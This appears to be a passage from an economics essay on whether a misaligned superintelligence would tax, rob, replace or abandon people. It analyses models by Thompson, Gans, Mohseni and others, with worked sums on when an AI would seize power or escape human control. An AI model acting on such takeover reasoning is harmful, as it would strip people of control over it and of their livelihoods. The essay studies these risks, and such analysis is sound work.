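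Leopold also shared none of the Congo's hardships, and never went there. He sent armed men to Congolese villages to collect rubber quotas, but he did nothing like this in Belgium, where he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with a parliament. His character was presumably the same in both countries, so he probably treated the Belgians better because they could refuse him.

### Workers who could leave

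The United Fruit Company, an American firm that grew bananas across Central America, is an unlikely example of good treatment. It is associated with bribery and with governments that served it, the original "banana republics". In 1928 the Colombian army shot striking workers from its plantations at Ciénaga. In Costa Rica it held a large land concession from 1899 to 1984.

Méndez and Van Patten (2022), in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, used census data from 1973 to 2011 to compare homes on either side of the concession's border, in places where the land had been assigned for reasons unrelated to later living standards. They found that the company had a lasting positive effect on living standards, which they attribute to its heavy spending on local services, especially schools and health care. Company documents indicate that it spent this money because its managers worried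 about attracting and keeping enough workers.

Workers had somewhere else to go. Coffee had long been Costa Rica's main export, and bananas only caught up with it in value by 1905, according to the article's supplement. Méndez and Van Patten show that the company invested more where workers could move more easily. In a Cato Institute brief, they add that where workers can't easily move, such a company can make the area, and even the whole country, worse off. Ramondo (2020), discussing an earlier version of the study, describes the result as a case in which workers' mobility and an attractive alternative offset the power of a dominant employer.

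This evidence is directly relevant to the clinic in the last section, which a ruler with a stake in output had no reason to build. Suppose a worker could earn a living worth 6 to him on a coffee farm, so a banana company has to offer him at least as much. It could pay him 6 in wages, or pay him 4 and provide a clinic that costs 1 per worker and that he values at 2. He is equally well off either way, but the company saves 1 by providing the clinic. It gains even if the clinic adds nothing to the harvest, because the worker wants the clinic and will accept lower wages in return.

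Now suppose he can't leave, and the company needs to give him only the 3 worth of food that keeps him fit to work. The clinic can't replace any of the food, so it would raise the cost of keeping him to 4. The company would build the clinic only if it increased the harvest by at least 1.

The ability to leave can protect things that an owner's stake in output does not. A slaveholder had a nearly complete share of output, yet had no reason even to feed a small child enough meat. A worker who can leave may value a clinic that treats his elderly mother, a school for his daughter, or a free Sunday. An employer who wants him to stay has to take his wishes into account, including his concern for people who will never work for the company.

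Enslaved people could leave only by escaping, and the risk of escape probably cost their owners money. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, find that in 1860, the places where enslaved people lived and the value of what they earned were related to disease, the quality of the land and how easy it was to escape. In their model, owners choose people's work and location for profit rather than for the workers' welfare. An owner who feared that someone would escape might treat him better, but moving him further from the border or hiring more slave-catchers might be cheaper.

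Owners have often tried to stop people leaving when labour became scarce. The Black Death killed so many people in fourteenth-century Europe that the survivors' labour became much more valuable. In the west, lords competed for tenants and serfdom declined, but in much of eastern Europe, lords later bound peasants more tightly to the land. Historians disagree about why the regions diverged, but eastern lords had as much reason as western ones to want healthy peasants. High prices for enslaved people in the American South likewise gave owners a reason to feed teenagers but not to free them.

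The Costa Rican evidence has its own limits. The census data begin in 1973, late in the company's stay, and show how households lived rather than how managers treated workers in the fields. They also don't show what happened to people the company didn't want to keep. A worker too ill to pick fruit could leave, but the company would lose nothing if he did, so it had less reason to heed his wishes unless healthy workers expected to end up in the same position.

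Freedom to leave also helps a worker only to the extent that he has somewhere better to go. If United Fruit had owned the coffee farms too, its workers could have changed farms as often as they liked, but the schools and clinics would not have helped the company keep them.

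## The argument that a superintelligence would tax people rather than destroy them

United Fruit's workers got schools and clinics because they could leave, while enslaved people, who couldn't, got little more than what was profitable for their owners to provide. Thompson, the economist who applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligence, expects people's treatment to depend on whether they could punish the AI, leave it or refuse to work for it. But he argues that even people who could neither punish nor escape the AI would avoid the worst if it was patient, because it would gain more by taxing them than by taking everything.

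Many writers on AI risk expect worse. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Thompson accepts most of the premises. His AI wants resources and is misaligned, which here means that it gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it.

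Thompson works through four cases in which people's position gets progressively weaker. Cowen, who had promised to share serious models of AI doom, shared the paper in November 2025 in the Marginal Revolution post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*. He called the paper a contribution to a literature, not the final word, and did not assess its argument.

### People who can punish the AI

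In the mildest case, a government is still strong enough to punish theft. It might fine the AI, limit its electricity or computing power, or cut off its internet access. The AI gains most from stealing without punishment, less from buying, and least from stealing and being punished, so it buys the zinc if it expects punishment.

Punishment also costs people something, so they will punish a theft only if doing so costs less than the theft. Suppose that recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost 4. People would punish a theft that cost them 10 but not one that cost them 3, so the AI commits only the smaller theft. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. But the model contains only one theft, and an AI could commit thousands. A government that expected a long series of small thefts would have good reason to punish the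 first, even at a loss.

The power to punish may also fade as the AI grows more productive. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between people and an AI and measures the damage people could do as a fraction of what the AI can produce. If people could destroy 30 units of output, an AI that produced 50 could lose 60% of its output, but one that produced 50,000 could lose only 0.06% and would have little reason to bargain. Suppose people need a fifth of the world's resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI neither needs them nor cares about them, they can secure that fifth only by being able to destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce.

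### People who can leave

Thompson then supposes that no government can punish the AI but several equally strong AIs each control a territory. The local AI can steal everything or "skim", taking less so that people stay. If it ever steals everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory and never bring it back. A patient AI skims, because it would lose too much in later years if people left. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

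People gain by leaving only if the rival takes less. Thompson suggests that it might, for instance because it needs little zinc or is kinder. If the two AIs were alike, people would gain nothing by moving, and the local AI would have no reason to take less. The AIs might also agree to take the same amount, much as lords in eastern Europe agreed to return each other's runaway peasants. Thompson allows for such collusion and treats people facing it as having nowhere to go.

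Even real competition protects people only up to a point. Suppose people produce 100 a year, a rival would take 50, and moving would lose them the equivalent of another 10 a year. The local AI can then take almost 60 before anyone leaves. Thompson's model fixes the amount the AI skims, but an AI that could choose would take about as much as it could without making people leave.

### People who have nowhere to go

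The third case is Olson's, in which a single AI has no equal, people can't escape it, and it can go on taking from them indefinitely. It therefore has an encompassing interest in what they produce. Seizing everything this year would leave people little reason to make more zinc, while taking a smaller amount as a tax every year would leave them a reason to keep working.

Write S for what the AI gains in the year it seizes everything, s for what it gains in each later year from people who have lost everything, and T for the yearly tax. Let δ be the AI's discount factor. Taxing people forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and a seizure is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI prefers the tax when

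T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by not seizing everything, and the denominator is how much its yearly takings would fall if it did.

Thompson gives no numbers, but if S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values the taxes at 400 and the seizure at 190, so it taxes. One with a discount factor of 0.5 values the taxes at 80 and the seizure at 110, so it seizes. The same rule covers the mill, where S is 100, T is 8 and s is zero, so the ruler seizes it at any discount factor below 0.92.

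The condition assumes that production never recovers after a seizure. Suppose people trusted the AI again after two poor years and produced as much as before. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 could then seize 100 in one year and 10 in each of the next two, and repeat this every three years. That would be worth 432 to it, more than the 400 from steady taxes. People who saw the pattern would presumably stop trusting the AI, but it could profit from anyone who forgave it quickly.

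Thompson adds that the AI might limit itself, perhaps by promising a fixed tax schedule, fair procedures before it takes anything, or a cap on its share. If people believed the promise, they would produce more, and the AI might gain more from the extra zinc than it lost by holding back. Olson's kings had the same reason to make promises and the same difficulty getting people to believe them. An AI whose discount factor is above the threshold has no reason to seize everything, so its promise not to would be believable if people knew how patient it was, but they would have to guess. Mohseni, drawing on the theory of conflict, adds that people have little reason to trust the promises of an AI that is still gaining power, since it could later insist on better terms.

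### Whether the AI would be patient

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be well above the threshold. An AI can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future, and it should give the future more weight than a human ruler does.

An AI that could last forever might still lose control of people if a newer system replaced it or a rival overpowered it. If it cared about next year's zinc as much as this year's but had a one in three chance each year of losing control, its discount factor would be 0.67, right at the threshold. An AI in a secure position would face a much lower risk. One of several competing systems might face a higher risk if each expected the others to improve quickly.

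A secure AI may also want resources early because it can use them to get more. Thompson's model leaves out investment. A paperclip maker that cares only about how many paperclips it eventually makes might use seized zinc to build mines and factories. If its resources grew by 50% a year, a unit next year would be worth only 1/1.5 as much to it as a unit now, which again gives 0.67. If they doubled every year, the taxes would be worth 80 in today's terms and the seizure 110, so even a far-sighted AI would seize everything. An AI capable of remaking an economy might well achieve such growth for a time.

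The philosophers Joseph Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley have suggested that AI would be safer if it cared only about the short term, because it would be less likely to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that this may backfire, because a powerful AI of this kind will take everything at once.

Both claims can be right, because Thompson's AI already has power and the proposal is meant to stop an AI from seeking it. Suppose that overpowering people would cost the AI 120 this year, and that it could start taking from them next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values control at 360, so it overpowers them. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would seize everything as soon as it could, but that prospect is worth only 55 to it today, so it doesn't try. Short-sightedness protects people from this AI unless someone hands it control or the cost of taking control falls far enough.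 In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) similarly calculates that an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of being switched off at each step values staying under human control at about 50 steps of reward, and escaping it at about 99 minus the cost of the takeover.

### What the tax leaves people

If the AI chooses to tax, people's lives depend on the size of the tax. Thompson assumes that the AI leaves them just enough to have a reason to keep making zinc, but he doesn't derive the amount.

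The condition becomes easier to meet as the tax rises. Suppose people produce a total of 100 a year under each tax in the table, and a seizure would leave the AI with 10 a year afterwards.

| Yearly tax | Left to people | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.44 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.22 |

An AI that can take 80 a year without discouraging production needs little patience to prefer taxes, because taxing is almost as profitable as seizing everything. The claim that little patience is enough is therefore strongest when the AI leaves people the least.

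In Olson's model, the tax is limited because people work less as the rate goes up. McGuire's ruler, who can charge each person a fixed sum, pushes people down to the lowest level of welfare at which he can stay in power. An AI that nobody could overthrow could push them further, to the lowest level at which they were still able and willing to work.

Thompson leaves out the half of Olson's argument that concerns public goods. He writes that the AI may have an incentive to nurture humanity, but the AI in his model only decides how much to take and never spends anything on people. Adding public goods would help his case somewhat. Under the reciprocal rule, an AI that received most of any extra output would provide more roads and vaccines than a ruler with a one-third share, but it still wouldn't provide the clinic for people past working age.

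The AI never trades in this case. Trade would be best for people, but Thompson assumes that it brings the AI less each year than robbing people it has already ruined. He reasons that the AI gets zinc for nothing by taxing people but must pay the market price to buy it. That is true for a fixed amount of zinc, but people might make far more if they were properly paid. If they produced 200 and the AI paid them 150, it would gain 50 a year, more than the 40 it gets from the tax. Thompson's ranking excludes this possibility, and he doesn't argue against it.

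In the same way, he ranks the tax above what the AI could get from ruined people. People who have lost everything produce little because they have no reason to work, but an AI this strong could force them to. If forced labour brought in 50 a year after the cost of guards, the AI would gain more from a seizure than from taxes in every year, and no amount of patience would lead it to tax.

Thompson thinks enslavement would follow the same logic as taxation. Torture that reduced output would leave the AI with less to extract, and a patient AI would provide food, health care and education if they raised what it could extract over the long run. He concludes that its self-interest would shield people from "gratuitous cruelty". Slaveholders in the American South had this interest too, but they still underfed small children because better food wouldn't have been profitable, so that cruelty wasn't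 gratuitous.

The result is better than extinction, and Thompson is right that a strong AI with no concern for people need not kill them. But he counts the taxed population as having avoided catastrophe, although in this case people have no moves and their welfare depends entirely on what the AI chooses. They would be "permanently disempowered", a danger of superintelligence that Thompson cites from Carlsmith earlier in the paper.

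Mohseni uses a more demanding standard: whether people do better than they did before AI existed. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the bargain failed. If people's lives were worth 100 to them before AI, and a conflict with it would reduce that to 30, they would accept a deal worth 35. In Thompson's own payoffs, people also lose under the tax, though less than they would from a seizure. Mohseni concludes that once people can neither supply what the AI needs nor do it enough damage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them.

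### People who won't work until the AI pays

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI meets people only once and so has no interest in what they produce later. This might happen if many AIs had uncertain claims on the same people. People expect the AI to take all their zinc if they make a lot, so they make only what they need to live on. The AI then gains almost nothing by robbing them. But it has reason to pay them in advance to make more, because it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet.

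Suppose the AI would gain 60 from the zinc once people delivered it, or 50 straight away by ignoring them and doing something else. It pays in advance if its discount factor is at least 50/60, or about 0.83. A less patient AI leaves people to live on what they make for themselves. Thompson took the idea from economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

One strength of the argument is that it doesn't require people to organise. Olson thought that a million strangers could rarely act together, but anyone who expects to be robbed has a private reason to produce little, like the farmer who won't sow a second field.

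Thompson says that people's welfare gets worse from each case to the next. But people in the fourth case, whom the AI pays in advance, receive the highest payoff in the model, the same as when a government could punish theft. People in the third case lose part of what they make every year. The difference arises largely because Thompson lets people refuse to produce in the fourth case but gives them no choices in the third. He doesn't explain why people whom an AI taxed every year couldn't refuse as well.

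The AI's ranking of its options also changes. In the third case it would rather rob ruined people than trade with prosperous ones, but in the fourth it would rather trade with prosperous people than rob those who produce only enough to live on. If it kept the ranking from the third case, it would never pay in advance.

A larger problem is that Thompson's AI can steal, trade or ignore people, but it cannot threaten them. An AI too strong for any government to punish could presumably threaten people as effectively as the companies in the Congo Free State, which used violence to make villagers gather rubber that nobody had yet collected. The game also ends as soon as people hand over the zinc, so the AI cannot take back what it paid. If it could, people would be safer taking payment in food or medicine that they used up at once than in gold.

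Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting their air. It has little reason to steal from them, and they might pay it to stop polluting. Suppose filtering its smoke would cost the AI 5 and spare people harm worth 50. Any payment between 5 and 50 would leave both sides better off, and Thompson notes that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay.

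To pay the AI to stop polluting, people still need something it wants, and an AI that can make everything for itself may want nothing they have. Someone also has to enforce the agreement, and Thompson recognises this by requiring that the cost of enforcement be low. If people did pay, the AI would learn that it could earn money by polluting, and it might build a second smoky factory just to be paid to stop.

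### An AI that avoids making a stronger one

In Thompson's model, the AI already has overwhelming power and holds back to protect its income. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans gives a reason why an AI might never acquire that power. He begins with an economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without losing anything. In that economy, a paperclip-making AI that is stronger than every human and can always use more resources would take everything. But the AI has no power when someone first switches it on, so it would have to acquire it.

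Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. An AI built to make paperclips then faces the same problem as people who build a superintelligence. The specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and want different things, so it could take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI would end up making no paperclips, so it doesn't switch the specialist on. It does switch on AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, because they can't take anything from it. Those research AIs won't create a power-seeking AI either, because it could take their resources too.

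The paperclip-making AI might try to design a specialist that gathers power, hands over the resources and stops. Gans doubts that this would work, because the specialist could never be certain that it had finished or that its maker wouldn't need it again, so it would keep some resources and go on gathering power. He thinks the paperclip maker would have no clear advantage over people in solving this problem.

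Gans's argument gives people a stronger guarantee than Thompson's. An AI without the power to take things has to buy them, so Gans concludes that it can't make people worse off. This is true of people who choose to trade with it, but others might have to pay more for zinc. The AI also holds back even if it is impatient, because it would lose everything as soon as the specialist became stronger.

As Gans acknowledges, the argument fails if the AI can become stronger without creating something that has different goals. He says his paper can't settle whether a single AI could learn to gain power while keeping its original goal. If it could, nothing in his argument would stop it from taking everything. Exact copies of the AI might also avoid the problem, since they would all share the goal of making paperclips. Thompson deliberately considers the harder case, in which the AI is strong enough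 to control any AIs it employs.

Gans's argument also doesn't show that people would refrain from switching on a power-seeking AI. A government that wanted a weapon could do so, and it might believe that it could keep control.

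## What happens to the stake when output no longer needs people

Thompson's AI taxes people instead of robbing them because it wants the zinc they will go on making. The argument depends on the AI never finding another source of zinc. An AI strong enough to defy every government could presumably build machines to mine it.

### Replacing people instead of taxing them

Thompson lets this AI trade, tax or steal. Suppose that it can also replace people. In the last section's example, a seizure brought it 100 in the first year and 10 in each later year, while a tax brought it 40 every year. Let the machines cost 100 this year and bring in 60 every year after that, figures as invented as the others. For an AI with a discount factor of δ, replacing people is worth

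60δ/(1 − δ) − 100.

| Discount factor | Value of seizing everything | Value of taxing every year | Value of replacing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.95 | 290 | 800 | 1,040 |

The AI seizes everything if its discount factor is below 0.67, taxes people if it is between 0.67 and 0.875, and replaces them if it is above 0.875. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, with a high discount factor. In his model that patience protects people, but here it leads the AI to replace them, giving up their taxes to get the machines' later output.

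In general, if the tax brings in T a year and the machines cost K and bring in M a year, the AI prefers the machines to the tax when

δ ≥ (T + K)/(M + K).

With the figures above, the threshold is 140/160, or 0.875. Cheaper or more productive machines lower it, to 0.82 if they cost 50 and to 0.70 if they still cost 100 but bring in 100 a year.

The AI could also make people pay for the machines that replace them. Seizing 100 from people this year and spending it all on machines is worth 60δ/(1 − δ) to the AI, which is more than the tax is worth at any discount factor above 0.67. The tax is then never the AI's best choice, because an impatient AI does better by seizing the 100 and keeping it, and a patient one does better by seizing it and buying machines.

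If good machines don't exist yet, a patient AI may tax people for years and switch to machines when they become cheap enough. People would suffer from the switch before it happened. In an earlier example, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 spent 50 to feed and teach a five-year-old, because the taxes from her forty years of work were worth about 83 to him. If machines will take over her work twenty years from now, she will pay tax for only ten years. Her taxes are then worth about 38 to him, so he won't spend the 50. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expect firms and individuals to spend less on skills once they see that AI may soon do the work.

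These sums treat people and machines as alternatives. If there were enough ore and land for both, the AI could collect 60 from the machines and 40 from the people. It would have a reason to give up the 40 only if people used something the machines needed, such as electricity or the land above the ore. People's safety therefore depends on whether they still produce enough to justify the resources they use, and Thompson argues that they would.

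### What comparative advantage guarantees

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less than other producers to make that good, even if another producer makes it better. Thompson argues that even if an AI were far better than people at making zinc, it would leave the zinc to them and could tax their output, because it could use the same processing power to design nanomachines or work on interstellar engineering.

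Suppose that with an hour of computing the AI could make either 100 kilograms of zinc or designs worth 100, so that for each kilogram of zinc it gives up designs worth 1. A person makes one kilogram an hour and can't design anything, so the AI gains by buying zinc from him for less than 1 a kilogram. He can earn up to 1 an hour, and if a day's food costs 5, he can earn enough to live on in ten hours.

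Suppose a better system makes 10,000 kilograms of zinc in an hour, while an hour of its design work is still worth 100. It gives up only 0.01 worth of designs for each kilogram it makes. The person still has the comparative advantage in zinc, but he can't earn more than 0.01 an hour. In ten hours he earns at most 0.10, a fiftieth of what he needs for food.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses. People still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer of them than before the car. No economic law ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that those jobs will pay above some threshold. Comparative advantage means that both sides gain from trade, but it doesn't determine how much they gain.

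Machines could leave a ruler who taxes people with nothing to tax. The goods people make would still be worth something, but less than the food they need. Everyone would then be in the position of a captive among Olson's hunters and gatherers, who wasn't worth guarding.

The economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, doubts that the AI would leave the zinc to people. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computing power. Some of that work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing unless more of it gets done or its price rises without limit. Growing food and producing energy are likely examples.

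If zinc is a bottleneck and the economy grows a hundredfold, a fixed number of people can't make enough of it, so the AI has to make zinc too. This fits trade theory, in which a large country trading with a small one may well make both goods, and its own costs then set the price. In Restrepo's model, a worker in such an industry earns the value of the computing power that would replace him.

People might also do work that the economy can grow without. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality and literature, and thinks people may keep much of this work. But it pays less than the computing power needed to replace them would cost, because otherwise someone would automate it.

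### Whether wages would cover food and land

In Restrepo's model, workers as a group never earn less than they did before AGI. If a representative thousand of them moved to a town without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as their old wages were worth. In a competitive economy, moving workers around can't raise output, so they must already be producing at least that much where they are, and their wages reflect it.

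But the town needs land and energy, and the AI economy can outbid it for both. Restrepo says his argument breaks down if such resources are scarce, though he thinks AGI would help supply more of them.

Land is central to the case made by Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land. To put invented numbers to it, let A stand for technology and suppose that

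output = A × labour^½ × capital^¼ × land^¼.

Suppose competitive wages always take half of all output and landowners always get a quarter. AI systems that can do any job then multiply the supply of labour by 10,000. Capital grows by the same factor, but the amount of land stays the same. Output rises a thousandfold, and so does the rent on an acre. The wage for each unit of work falls to a tenth, because wages are shared among 10,000 times as many workers. A person who lives on wages now has a tenth of their old income to buy food grown on land that costs a thousand times as much to rent.

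Better technology could prevent this. If A also rose tenfold, wages would be back where they started. Barnett thinks progress may well keep wages from falling for many years, but he doesn't expect it to do so forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages tended to fall to subsistence level, but they couldn't stay below it, because people died and the shortage of labour pushed wages back up. AI workers remove that limit because they need only electricity and hardware. Wages could settle at the cost of running a machine, even if nobody could live on that. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. These probabilities are one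 person's judgements and don't come from the formula.

The conclusion depends on machines being able to replace people completely. If one essential task still needed people, it would become very expensive as everything else became plentiful, and wages could rise enormously. Customers might also prefer a human teacher or nurse, which Barnett gives as one reason wages might hold up. Restrepo replies that a tireless system with the skill of the world's best doctors would win over most parents of a sick child.

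Wages are also only one kind of income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, because they also have income from sources such as investments. They published this through Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* likewise names political power and ownership of capital as ways people could do well when AGI can outwork them for ten cents an hour. Restrepo argues that even where land is scarce, wages and rents together would rise, and people own the land.

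Olson's argument bears on whether people would keep their property. His ruler leaves a mill alone because its owner, and everyone who heard about the seizure, would otherwise invest less. But a man who collects rent on a field full of computers does nothing to make the field produce, so the ruler could take it without losing output. Shares in a company would be safer as long as the ruler needed private savers to pay for the next factory. If the machines' own earnings paid for it, he could take the shares too and lose no output. So people's income would increasingly come from property that a ruler's stake in output gives him little reason to respect.

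A ruler could also compare what people pay with what the land they use would earn without them. Suppose a man pays 4 a year in tax and lives on food he grows on a plot that would bring in 3 a year if the ruler covered it with solar panels and computers. The ruler gains by letting him farm. If better computers raise what the plot would bring in to 5, the ruler gains by evicting him, even though he works as well as before.

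### Rulers who live on oil

Some governments, called rentier states, already live on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their people's work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI will put governments and companies in the same position, so they will lose their reason to invest in people. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with abundant natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine blame this partly on incentives. They argue that better schools earn an oil-funded state no more money, so it spends only what it needs to get the oil to the port.

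Olson's model doesn't predict that oil income will make an autocrat spend less on public goods. The autocrat in the worked example taxed people at 50%, spent 6.25 on public goods and kept 6.25. Suppose he also receives 100 a year from oil. His subjects' work is worth as much to him as before, and the last unit he spends on public goods still adds one unit to his tax receipts, so he still spends 6.25 and now keeps 106.25.

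If machines replace workers and reduce the value of anything people could make to a tenth of what it was, potential income from people's work falls from 20√G to 2√G. The ruler then spends only 0.0625 on public goods for them, a hundredth of what he spent before. His stake in the country's output may be as large as ever, but it would lead him to build power stations and guard the data centres.

The fear of losing power that Robinson modelled gives an oil-rich ruler a stronger reason to neglect people. Suppose a school costs him 5 and raises his later tax receipts by 8 in today's terms, but educated citizens add 0.1 percentage points to his chance of losing power. If being in power is worth 1,000 to him, the added risk costs him 1 and he builds the school. If oil makes it worth 10,000, the risk costs him 10 and he doesn't, though the school would still pay for itself. The political scientists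 Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, similarly think that welfare spending pays less in countries that live on natural resources, and that rulers there don't want the modern society it might create.

Drago and Laine's own example, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is weak because its minerals, worth more than $24 trillion, are untapped and so don't pay anyone. Nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, but the World Bank, which Drago and Laine cite, blames this on conflict, instability and authoritarian rule. Better evidence comes from the armed groups Sánchez de la Sierra studied in the east of the country, which had less use for tax offices and courts when coltan became more valuable.

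Eibl and Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly over $8,000 a head a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, when Sultan Qaboos came to power in Oman and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea, and both men were still ruling decades later. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, most people remained in abject poverty, and Obiang's small circle kept the money.

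Both rulers had a large stake and a long horizon, so neither explains why Omanis did so much better. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to survive, and that those who face a credible threat of revolt buy people off with welfare. Qaboos fought an armed rebellion in southern Oman in his first years. Their explanation fits Olson's theory poorly, since he thought rulers had little to fear from a discontented population. It fits better with the view that people fare well when a ruler needs their consent.

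Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil. It has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund, and it ranks near the top of the world for human development. Drago and Laine attribute this to the good government Norway had before it found oil. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that by then Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest bureaucracy and a working legal system. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

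These comparisons can't show how much of the trouble oil causes. A country may depend on oil because a bad government has already ruined the rest of the economy. Norway isn't a pure case either, since about 70% of its revenue comes from other sources. Its government needs people to work, and voters can also remove it. Nobody knows how a democracy would treat citizens whose work had become worthless.

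### Human rulers who no longer need workers

A country that lives on oil revenue still needs people to run the wells, keep the accounts and serve in the army. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse because AI and robots could do all of these jobs, and because AI doesn't run out. Saudi Arabia has some reason to develop other industries before the world stops buying oil, but a government that lived on revenue from AI might never need to.

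Kulveit and colleagues stress that governments depend on soldiers and police. A government can't treat them or the families they come from too badly, because they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove both restraints. An army is also the one group to which Olson's doubts about rebellion hardly apply. If machines replaced it, those doubts would apply to nearly everyone left.

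Some historical evidence suggests that weapons affect who has power. Drago and Laine cite work by McInnes and others on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could have good weapons. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population. The new infantry armies displaced the chariot elite, and economic inequality fell. Cheap autonomous drones might help rebels as iron helped foot soldiers, but Drago and Laine think the drones could also make an armed uprising hopeless.

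Companies would have less reason to please people too. Drago and Laine describe technology firms that offered free meals and did their employees' laundry to keep them from leaving for a competitor. United Fruit built clinics for the same reason. If no employer wants a worker, being free to leave gives him no bargaining power, and the company has no reason to build a clinic.

The strongest evidence against the intelligence curse may be how rich democracies treat the old. Pensioners produce little that a government can tax, yet they receive a large part of its spending, mainly because they vote. Drago and Laine recognise that powerful people have reason to care about others who make them money or who affect their hold on power. People who stop making money for the powerful can still affect their hold on power.

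Governments support pensioners who no longer work, but pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and the government depends on those workers. If nobody worked, a government could ignore voters without losing anything it needed, except perhaps its legitimacy. Norway's experience suggests that institutions built before oil wealth arrives can survive it. It is much harder to say whether they could survive if the state no longer needed its citizens as workers or soldiers.

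One remedy is to tax the companies that profit from AI and pay everyone an income. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, notes that the existing tax system assumes people earn wages. Governments would have to change it a good deal. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on company profits supplied only 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine add that governments compete with one another, so one that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its people might fall behind those that didn't.

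Kulveit and colleagues raise a different objection. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens has to keep their cooperation, but once it pays their incomes, it can withhold them. People who turned to the government because they had lost influence over the economy would then depend entirely on its good intentions.

If output had grown a thousandfold, a ruler with even a little goodwill could support everyone with a small fraction of it. But land limits how small that fraction could get. In the formula above, rents rise as fast as output, so if feeding everyone took a tenth of the land, it would always cost 2.5% of output, however rich the economy became. A kind ruler would hardly notice that, but one who wanted as much output as possible would still want the 2.5%, and Drago and Laine point out that greed and rivalry between states have no natural stopping point.

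A human ruler would still breathe the air and catch infectious diseases, and might want people to admire him. These ties, written earlier as v, would now be his only reasons to help people who couldn't pay taxes. They are real but limited, because a ruler with an army of machines and his own doctors has little to fear from other people's hunger.

### When nobody decides to abandon people

Drago and Laine write about powerful people and organisations that stop caring about ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control without anyone deciding that they should, and without an AI seizing power, which they call gradual disempowerment. People influence the economy, culture and government partly through their choices, such as voting and buying things, and partly by being necessary. Nobody notices the second kind of influence because it has always been there.

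In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received around 60% of national income for more than a century. Companies therefore make what people want, and people can pay because they work. As AI takes over the work, people would have less to spend, and companies would shift to making what the owners of the machines, or the machines themselves, were buying. In a milder outcome, people would stay comfortable but lose their influence. In a harsher one, AI systems would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they couldn't afford necessities.

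Olson's theory of lobbies explains why nobody might stop machines from replacing people. A company that replaces its workers keeps all the savings but bears only a tiny part of the damage to the tax base. A government that automates its army gains an advantage over its rivals, which then have to follow. None of them has an encompassing interest in keeping people necessary. Once machines produced most of the economy's output, a single ruler with a claim on all of it would have no such interest either.

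A government that judged the danger by people's pay and the taxes on it could feel secure until shortly before both fell. In a simplified simulation from *Gradual Disempowerment*, inspired by the work of Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first as AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before machines can do everything.

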